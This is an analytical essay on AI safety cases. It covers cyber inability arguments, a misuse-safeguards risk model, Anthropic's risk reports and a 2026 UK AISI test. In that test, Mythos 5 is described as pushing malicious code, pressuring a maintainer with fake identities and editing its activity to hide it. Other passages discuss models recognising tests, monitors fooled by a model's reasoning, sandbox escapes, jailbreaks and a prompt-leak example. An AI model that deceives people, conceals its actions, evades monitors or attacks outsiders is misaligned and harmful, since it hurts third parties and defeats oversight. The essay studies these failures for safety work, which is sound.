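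Suppose the cyber safety case contains the claim that the model stays at least five points below the apprentices' score of 40%. The indicator is the best score anyone has achieved with the model, and its threshold is 35%. The model scored 25% at release. Two months later, somebody publishes a free tool that raises the model's score to 38%.

The software flags the claim, and the claims above it lose their support one after another, which can take only seconds: that the model fails the proxy tasks, that it cannot help non-experts attack infrastructure, that it adds no unacceptable risk from conventional attacks, and that it is safe to deploy as far as cyber risk is concerned.

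People have to carry out the remaining steps. Analysts check whether the score is genuine, since the tool's developers might have tuned the tool on the answers to these exercises. If the score is genuine, they estimate how much the risk has risen. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of responses for self-driving cars, from lowering speeds or shrinking the operating area to taking the whole fleet off the road. An AI company could restrict the model's access to tools, limit who can use it or withdraw it.

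The company then revises the safety case. It might show that the new tool doesn't help in real attacks, or it might drop the inability argument and argue from safeguards instead. The software can show that an argument has failed, but it can't supply a better one. Newer methods calculate more than pass or fail. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), for example, uses indicator data to raise or lower the confidence in a claim, though people still have to decide what to do about the result.

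An indicator can only track a claim that somebody wrote down. If criminals used the model to conduct hundreds of ransom negotiations at once, its score on the hacking exercises would stay at 25%. Every indicator would be within its limits, and the safety case would appear sound.

Ratiu and colleagues point out that even a written claim can be false while its indicator looks normal, because the indicator measures only part of what the claim covers. A large safety case also has too many claims to monitor them all. They propose adding indicators of how well the other indicators work, such as a count of accidents that no lower-level indicator warned of. Such a count is a good way to discover that the safety case is missing something.

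Counting unexplained incidents to test whether a list of risk models is complete would work better for cars than for cyberattacks. A crash is usually obvious, and the company knows which car was involved. Attackers try to avoid detection, some victims don't disclose attacks, and investigators may never learn that an AI model helped. A low count of unexplained attacks would therefore be weak evidence that the list was complete.

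### When inability no longer holds

Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that inability arguments were unlikely to be the main focus of safety cases in the long run, because models would eventually cross dangerous thresholds. Google DeepMind planned for this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes one kind of safety case for models without dangerous capabilities and another, based on protective measures, for models that have them.

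For cyberattacks, the developers of the strongest models can no longer make a credible inability argument. By late 2026, leading models could find serious flaws in widely used software, which is close to the ability that the template's main example is meant to rule out. Training a model to refuse such requests does not make the argument credible, because the template's claim is about what the model could do without safeguards. A developer could still use the template for a much weaker model.

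*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a case where an inability argument fails because a hypothetical developer's AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, checks users' identities, screens requests and answers with separate AI classifiers, and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people to report "jailbreaks", ways of getting around the safeguards, and updates its models against them every 24 hours.

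The safety case has to show that these measures keep the expected harm below a limit. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A paid red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes as a measure of the extra work the safeguards create.

An "uplift model" converts that work into risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected harm per year is

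*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The safeguards change *p*(*t*). If an attacker needs time *s* to make some number of requests to an unrestricted assistant, and extra time *E* to get around the safeguards for those requests, then

*p*(*s* + *E*) with safeguards = *p*(*s*) without them

The uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant at all.

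Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, a successful one causes $200 million of damage, and every day of useful work with the assistant requires two more days of getting around its safeguards. Someone who spends six months on an attempt would therefore get only two months of useful work done.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with an unrestricted assistant | Success with safeguards |
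|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| **Expected harm per year** | | **$14 million** | **$350 million** | **$75 million** |

The unrestricted assistant adds $336 million of expected harm a year, and the safeguarded one adds $61 million. If the limit is $100 million, the developer may release the assistant only with safeguards. This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If the assistant's reputation attracted twice as many attackers, the safeguarded assistant would add $136 million and exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say developers should choose cautious values.

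The red team keeps working after release, so the estimated risk serves as an indicator with the limit as its threshold. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested this rule by simulating the sudden appearance of a "universal" jailbreak that made all the safeguards useless. With their example figures, novices needed so long to complete an attack that the risk took three months to exceed the limit, which left enough time for the one-month response.

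This safety case's completeness claim, C1, is that the assistant can push the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular pathway. The evidence for C1 is expert assessment of capability tests. If the experts have overlooked a second pathway, the top claim could be false even if the red team's results and the one-month rule are sound. The developer also needs to show that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues base this partly on the judgement that language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would have to re-examine that judgement for every new model.

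The example is also a poor fit for cyberattacks. It covers novices with less than $30,000, whereas criminal groups and governments have more money and skill. Cyberattacks can take many routes, so it is hard to write a representative set of harmful requests. A request to find the flaw in a piece of code may also come from either an attacker or the person trying to fix it. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. A skilled attacker might need only a handful of answers in one afternoon, which is too soon for a one-month deadline or a daily update to stop the attack.

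## Anthropic's risk reports and behaviour found after release

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest public documents to a full safety case for a deployed frontier model. They cover models that people use, whereas the cyber template was a proof of concept and the misuse example described a hypothetical developer. In each report, Anthropic names a catastrophic harm, argues that it is unlikely, presents evidence and admits weaknesses. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports.

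In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own records and acknowledged that its testing before release had given no warning of anything so serious.

### The reports since 2025

The first report was a pilot on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. It applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope, much as the FDA approves a medical device together with planned changes to it.

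Anthropic removed passages from the public version that could help people misuse its models or would reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic says in the pilot that METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team saw the full text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a sensible compromise, though the public has to rely on the reviewers for the parts it cannot see.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a broader Risk Report. A second Risk Report followed on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A misaligned model is one that does not reliably act as its developers intend.

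### The argument about sabotage

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the argument works. The harm it considers is sabotage, where a model acts on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, a model doing research inside an AI company might quietly weaken a safety test.

The first claim is about what to expect of a model before testing it. Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty of producing a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. The second claim rests on tests before release. Anthropic concludes from them that its models have no dangerous coherent goals and only limited "context-dependent" misalignment, which is bad behaviour that appears only in some circumstances.

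Like an inability argument, the claim that a model has no harmful goals would, if true, cover hazards that nobody has listed, because the model would not pursue such a goal by any route. But misalignment can be context-dependent, so Anthropic still needs a list of the contexts to test.

Other parts of the case concern a model's opportunities to do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitoring the company's internal coding agents and automatically reviewing changes to its infrastructure code. The company also confines the most autonomous agents to isolated environments or screens their actions. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the case combines a trustworthiness argument with a control argument.

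The chance that harm gets through is the chance that the model attempts it multiplied by the chance that the monitors miss the attempt. If a model attempts something harmful in one long task in 10,000, and the monitors miss one attempt in 100, harm gets through in one long task in a million. This calculation is valid only if the monitors catch the attempts that matter as often as they catch attempts in general.

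Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when a prompt told it to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In outside tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

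### What the reviewers disputed

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence about sabotage by Opus 4.6 generally clear but suggested more analysis in places. Anthropic gave METR a revised version of the report on 3 March, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. Anthropic can therefore revise its risk reports between editions.

METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Under Assurance 2.0, the conclusion would therefore count as unsupported rather than false.

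By August, Anthropic was less confident. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its best tests of research tasks had also become too easy, according to a security practitioner's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When a model has almost fully solved a test, the test cannot measure how much further the model's abilities extend.

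The August report also disclosed an error that no reviewer seems to have caught. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors. The February report appeared during this period, so Anthropic assessed the risk without knowing about the gap. A safety case can rely on a safeguard that passes its tests but is not connected to part of the system, and only a check of the running system will reveal this.

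In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he had doubted the reports would be worth much but has changed his mind. He found some of the August disclosures alarming, but he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and he had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He adds that this holds only if Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst. His judgement is fair, because if readers punish a company for every weakness it discloses, its next report will probably disclose fewer.

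### The institute's test in July 2026

UK AISI was comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. It did 122 runs across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, to measure the most the models could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of these runs. Nine were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, and the other was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

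In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July. UK AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the test, but its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within about an hour. The security team's check was a general one, like the check that stopped the Cruise car.

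The test itself may have been partly to blame. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the emphasis on the testers, writing that the institute had accidentally attacked others while running models with their safety filters off. UK AISI accepts part of this criticism. It had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic first responded that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

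Ordinary customers do not get Mythos 5 without safeguards or ask it to break into networks, so the test is weak evidence of how often such attacks would occur in normal use. But a claim about a model's dispositions is supposed to hold when other protections fail, and this test was run with those protections off.

### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

Anthropic had started looking for similar cases before UK AISI's alarm. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

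A fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not find it until August, while collecting transcripts for METR, because its first search had missed a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

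All four occurred in exercises built by one outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs |
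| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database |

The operators of the public software repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. Anthropic learned of the incident only when it searched for such incidents. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Like Utah's weekly sample of prescriptions, this could easily miss rare events. A random 5% of transcripts would have had only a 30% chance of including any of the seven runs involved in these incidents.

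Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

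The evidence for bias is fairly strong. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident.

### Information and instructions

In October, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the institute's test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes actions that went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. For UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, using a simulator with no internet connection to supply the responses.

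Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary. The investigators inserted into this summary as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the situation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, where "continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of continuing in these conditions is probably above 88%.

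Explicit instructions worked much better than information. Anthropic ran similar replays of Mythos 5's earlier incident, and the two sets of results fit together.

| What the investigators added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| UK AISI: 16 facts showing that the maintainer was real | Continued in 25 of 25 replays |
| UK AISI: the same facts and an instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |
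| Anthropic: signs that the internet was real | No clear change |
| Anthropic: a plain statement that the target was live and not a replica | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| Anthropic: a reminder of the rules just before the next action | Stopped in 90% |
| Anthropic: the same reminder three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% |

The last two rows matter for anyone relying on a rule in the prompt. Three steps of the model's own work removed more than half of the reminder's effect, and Mythos 5's incident ran to nearly 1,900 actions.

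Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Across the models they tested, they identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 17% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This argument is particularly worrying because the better the model understands that an attack would be wrong, the more convinced it becomes that the target is fake. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although it really was 2026.

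These replays are limited because they begin when the attack is already under way, and Anthropic found that models tend to continue what they have started. The results also depend on what the models are asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in three models, all from Anthropic.

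### Which claims are now in doubt

UK AISI's test is a defeater for only parts of the sabotage argument. Mythos 5 was trying to complete the exercise it had been given, so the incident is little evidence of a hidden goal. It does cast doubt on the second claim's finding that context-dependent misalignment is "limited".

This hazard was partly on the list. Anthropic had reported milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, and its warning about the single-minded pursuit of a narrow objective fits a hacking exercise fairly well. As with the Nimrod's fire, the hazard was listed but wrongly assessed. Nobody had listed the context, though. Anthropic says it had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test, and expects that other gaps remain.

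The list of contexts matters because the rate of misconduct varies widely between them. The first three incidents involved six runs among roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 24,000. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The comparison is rough, since UK AISI also counted less serious actions and some agents reused accounts that another agent had left behind. Still, an average over familiar tests would not have predicted the rate in UK AISI's test.

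The incidents also weaken the first claim, which relies partly on experience with earlier models. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises in which a model could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 often reached a length limit before the exercise ended, so its true rate may be higher, but its behaviour would still have been a poor guide to that of Mythos 5.

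The claim about monitoring may be weakened the most. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed Mythos 5's earlier incident because its reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. So the attempt and the failure to detect it can have the same cause, just as a pump's motor and rate monitor can fail together if they share a power supply. In the example of one attempt in 10,000 tasks, if half of the attempts came with reasoning that caused the monitor to miss them, harm would get through in one task in 20,000 instead of one in a million.

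Anthropic's other safeguards did better in the same tests. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour, and the cyber filters on a released model would have stopped all three main incidents. These results support the company's view that such attacks are unlikely to succeed in ordinary use.

In September Anthropic also wrote that, in the four incidents from its own records, Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal its actions. It expressly excluded UK AISI's test from that assessment. An agent in that test did both when it disguised its earlier activity and left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge.

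The August report covers a period that ended ten days before the attack began, although Anthropic published it ten days after UK AISI's disclosure. Anthropic set out its reassessment in separate posts on 31 August, 9 September and 23 October rather than in a new edition of the report, and promised to say more about its security work in the next report. Under Assurance 2.0, the claims in doubt would have become unsupported at once. A reader who has only the August report cannot tell that Anthropic later changed its account of how serious the known problems were.

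### When a model recognises the test

A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, because attacking a fake target seems harmless. The 100 simulated exercises showed signs of both effects.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack | Runs in which it stated that its tools' results were fake |
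|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model usually recognised the simulation, though its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Mythos 5's 60% is more informative because the model considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment, although it identified this purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards.

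Newer Claude models attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether test awareness or better training explains the drop in attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation. When it added more alignment exercises, models showed less biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of their training.

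A simple model shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, which happens in a share *a* of runs, and attacks at rate *r* otherwise. The observed rate is then

*q* = (1 − *a*)*r*

Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, so only the runs in which it did not recognise the test say anything about *r*.

| Share of runs recognised | Runs that count | 95% upper bound on the rate in other runs |
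|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1% |
| 50% | 150 | 2% |
| 90% | 30 | 10% |
| 98% | 6 | 39% |

If Opus 5.5 is as dangerous as Mythos 5 when it does not recognise a test, it must have recognised more than 98% of runs as tests. Counting the three runs of each exercise as one, because they are not fully independent, lowers the figure to about 97%. If recognition were random, it would be unlikely to explain the whole improvement by itself. But the same software produced all 100 exercises, so recognition may not be random. A model that had learned the software's telltale signs might recognise every exercise, and more runs would then add no evidence.

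Different tests of the same models also produced very different results. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions 1% and 0.3% of the time in UK AISI's exercises, but about 30% of the time in Anthropic's simulation of Mythos 5's earlier incident. In the simulation, they did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. A safety case that quoted only one of these results would mislead readers about how much the developers know.

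Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement that found this kind of reasoning in 0.76% of the company's internal use of a model. At that rate, a million internal tasks would include about 7,600 in which the model might discount the consequences of its actions. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour from a model that recognises the test deserves much less weight, because a model that is dangerous outside tests would probably behave just as well.

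## Two 2026 proposals for rebuilding AI safety cases

Months before Mythos 5's attacks, two groups of researchers published nearly opposite advice about unlisted hazards. In January 2026, a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argued that nobody can fully list an AI system's hazards before people use it, so developers should build the safety case around what testing continues to find. In March, Feakins and colleagues at York argued that AI developers had left out most of the established work of finding and reducing hazards, and should start with that work.

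### The case against a full list

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, most of them for AI. The studies usually claimed that a system was safe under stated conditions and supported the claim with test results. They often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was, and they were inconsistent about how recent, independent or repeatable the evidence had to be. At most a tenth of them connected their claims to monitoring after release.

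Lee and colleagues think that AI breaks the assumptions behind methods such as FMEA and fault trees. Developers train a language model to predict text and only afterwards find out what it can do. Its behaviour then depends on the prompts, documents and tools that other people give it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know when the supplier changes the model. They acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with chance, human operators and gradual drift, but they think AI differs in how much uncertainty remains after the design is finished.

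They conclude that an AI safety case can't be complete at the start, so its credibility should come from being easy to recheck and revise. That is sensible advice for maintaining a case, but being easy to revise doesn't make the current argument sound.

They propose four patterns, or reusable outlines of an argument, which a developer can combine.

| Pattern | When it applies | Top claim | Main support |
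|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Testing keeps revealing new hazards | The system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls | Enforced limits, an explanation and fix for each hazard found, and a measured rate for what remains |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | Nobody knows the right answers or how safe existing practice is | The system is at least as safe as a named alternative | Comparisons of consistency, ability and performance in adversarial exercises |
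| Continuous evolution | The model, its data or its tools keep changing | The system is still acceptably safe after an update | A change procedure, comparison with the earlier version, and safety performance indicators |
| Threshold-based acceptance | Several numerical limits apply and may conflict | The system meets the relevant limits | Measurements, and a rule fixed in advance for combining them |

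The continuous-evolution pattern builds on the dynamic safety cases of 2024, but one of its conditions is too weak. Lee and colleagues require that an update show no statistically significant degradation compared with the earlier version, and a small enough test will almost never detect any. If harmful answers rose from 5 in 500 to 10 in 500, the increase would not be statistically significant, so the update would meet the condition even though the rate had doubled. The developer should have to show that the rate has risen by less than a stated amount, as Fibresolve's protocol required.

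### A leaked prompt, from claim to update trigger

Lee and colleagues illustrate the discovery-driven pattern with a sketch about prompt leakage, in which a user gets an AI system to reveal its hidden instructions. The sketch has no figures, so suppose that a company builds an assistant to answer staff questions about internal documents, and that the assistant's hidden instructions include how the company detects expense fraud.

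The claim is that the assistant is safe for this task as long as only staff can log in and the assistant can't send messages or reach the internet. Part of the support is deductive, since an assistant with no way to send a message can't send its instructions to anyone outside the company, whatever it learned in training. The evidence would be the network settings and a failed attempt to send data out.

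Another part is abductive: it reasons from an observation to the most plausible explanation. During testing, the assistant refuses to state its instructions but translates them into French. The team suspects that the assistant treats them as ordinary text, tests rival explanations, and adds a filter that blocks any answer resembling the instructions in any language. Lee and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning depends on expert judgement and is open to confirmation bias.

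The last part is statistical. The company sets a limit of one leak in 1,000 attempts. Testers then make 3,000 attempts against the filtered assistant without a leak, which is just enough to support that limit under the 3/*n* rule.

Lee and colleagues want the results linked to monitoring triggers, but don't say what the triggers should be. Sensible triggers would be a leak while the assistant is in use, a new version of the underlying model, or a new tool. If the company later lets the assistant send email, the deductive part fails, and the top claim has no support until someone revises the argument.

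### An AI that scores government tenders

The full case study in the CSIRO paper uses the marginal-risk pattern. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract, and a pilot replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nobody has a list of correct scores, so the claim is that a person and the AI together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. On 200 synthetic tenders, the two people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI, with continued monitoring of agreement and fairness.

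The published figures don't support such a broad conclusion. In 200 tenders, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender. If each tender counts once and the two pairs' errors are unrelated, the margin of error is more than 3 points either way, so the mixed pair could be twice as inconsistent as the two people. The study also set its limit at 5% inconsistency, so a pair two-thirds more inconsistent than the two people would have passed.

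Consistent scores aren't necessarily correct either, since two reviewers can agree on the same unfair score. Because the tenders were synthetic, no real bidder had a reason to manipulate the AI, for example by hiding an instruction in white text to award full marks. A reviewer who still read every bid carefully would probably notice, but one who had come to trust the AI might not. Analysts could have found this risk through an ordinary hazard analysis by asking who gains from a wrong score.

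Comparisons also depend on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that AI developers compare their models with human performance, their own earlier models or competitors' models. Risk can then rise across the industry while every company truthfully reports that its new model is little riskier than the last. Ten successive increases of 5% would make the final model 63% riskier than the original.

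### Releasing a system before discovery ends

The 3,000 clean attempts in the leakage example put an upper bound on the rate of leaks by the methods the testers used, but not on the rate of other harmful behaviour. The claim that the assistant is safe for its task therefore still needs the completeness claim K, which discovery-driven testing can't establish while the testers are still discovering hazards.

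Use also uncovers rare behaviour much faster than testing does. A harmful behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service with a million daily conversations. Discovering a hazard this way harms users. That may be acceptable if each occurrence does little harm and the company reacts quickly, but not if the first occurrence could be a catastrophe.

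The deductive part of the pattern is more useful here, because it can limit the harm from behaviour that nobody has identified. A company could reasonably release the document assistant before it had finished looking for hazards, since the assistant can't act outside the company. Releasing an agent that browses the internet and runs programs would be much harder to justify, because controls strict enough to limit every kind of harm would also stop the agent from doing most of its work.

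Lee and colleagues give no rule for deciding when testers have discovered enough. The Good-Turing estimate could be a starting point. If testers have recorded 50 failures and 12 of those are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 24%. A developer would struggle to defend a release at that level but would have a better case at 1%. Even a 1% estimate may not hold for attackers, who may search differently from testers.

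### What AI developers left out

Developers often justify AI safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues object that this record is irrelevant if developers borrow the name without the techniques. Their objection is sound, but the record is also weaker than it looks. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, also from York, acknowledge in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

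According to Feakins and colleagues, most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because the developer can't find a problem. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, with testing as only one step. They want AI developers to consider hazards before training, for example when choosing the data or deciding whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't read.

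Feakins and colleagues also recommend hazard logs, which would probably improve on current practice. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework concentrates on catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage gets that large. In ordinary safety engineering, severity is a separate entry in the log, so engineers would also record mild cases, which can give early warning. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness in earlier models, and an open log entry with a named owner might have prompted it to test for recklessness in more settings.

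Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally ask the risk owner to accept what remains. Feakins and colleagues apply these steps to a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The model learns about such weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant passage. Training on human ratings makes the model refuse dangerous requests more often, but it still answers some. The developer can then teach the model its written safety rules and train it to reason about them before answering. The risk owner may also have to accept that training on human ratings can make the model more inclined to flatter its users.

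They are less convincing about extreme risks. They note that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to give the risk infinite severity, and suggest that ALARP eases the problem. But if the harm were infinite, no safety measure could be grossly disproportionate, so ALARP would forbid release while any further risk reduction was possible. A developer would first need limits on probability. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

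### York's argument in GSN

Feakins and colleagues draw an example safety case in GSN whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. The argument addresses two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and output that helps someone build a CBRN weapon. For each event, whoever writes the case must show that controls are sufficient during development, at deployment and afterwards.

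| Hazardous event | Control | Evidence the developer would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | Train the model by supervising the steps of its reasoning | Its stated reasoning is X% more faithful |
| Deceptive alignment | Inspect the model's internal workings | Under X% of examples show that it knew it was in a test |
| Deceptive alignment | Monitor it in use | X% accuracy in detecting unfaithful reasoning, compared with human checks |
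| CBRN output | Filter the training data | X% fewer harmful answers than earlier models gave |
| CBRN output | Give the model written rules | More than X hours of red-team work before a jailbreak |
| CBRN output | Check who is using the model | Only identified organisations can train it further |

This covers much more of a model's life cycle than the cyber inability template does. The blank percentages are normal in an example, but Feakins and colleagues don't say how large X has to be. "Sufficiently controlled" has no threshold, which is one of the weaknesses Lee and colleagues found in their review. The diagram also offers two definitions of deceptive alignment, and nobody can say how often the hazard occurs until the developer chooses one.

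The list of hazardous events contains only these two and "etc". The diagram has a marker, beside the step from the list to the subgoals, for confidence that the list is complete and relevant. The argument therefore has a place for the completeness claim K, as eliminative argumentation does, but the example provides no support for it.

### Hazard analysis when there is no precedent

Developers can remove a hazard at the design stage only if someone has identified it. Removal also seems to work better for some hazards than others. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering the training data can robustly keep knowledge of complex scientific subjects out of a model, but is less effective against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. York's approach should therefore work better for CBRN knowledge than for deception, which is a tendency rather than a body of facts.

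Finding the hazard is harder still. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they reflect what attracted attention more than what is likely or severe. They also omit events that have not yet happened. Published lists of AI risks help teams avoid blind spots but can seem complete when they are not. Developers' own frameworks also focus more on what a model can do and tends to do than on the tools and access people give it.

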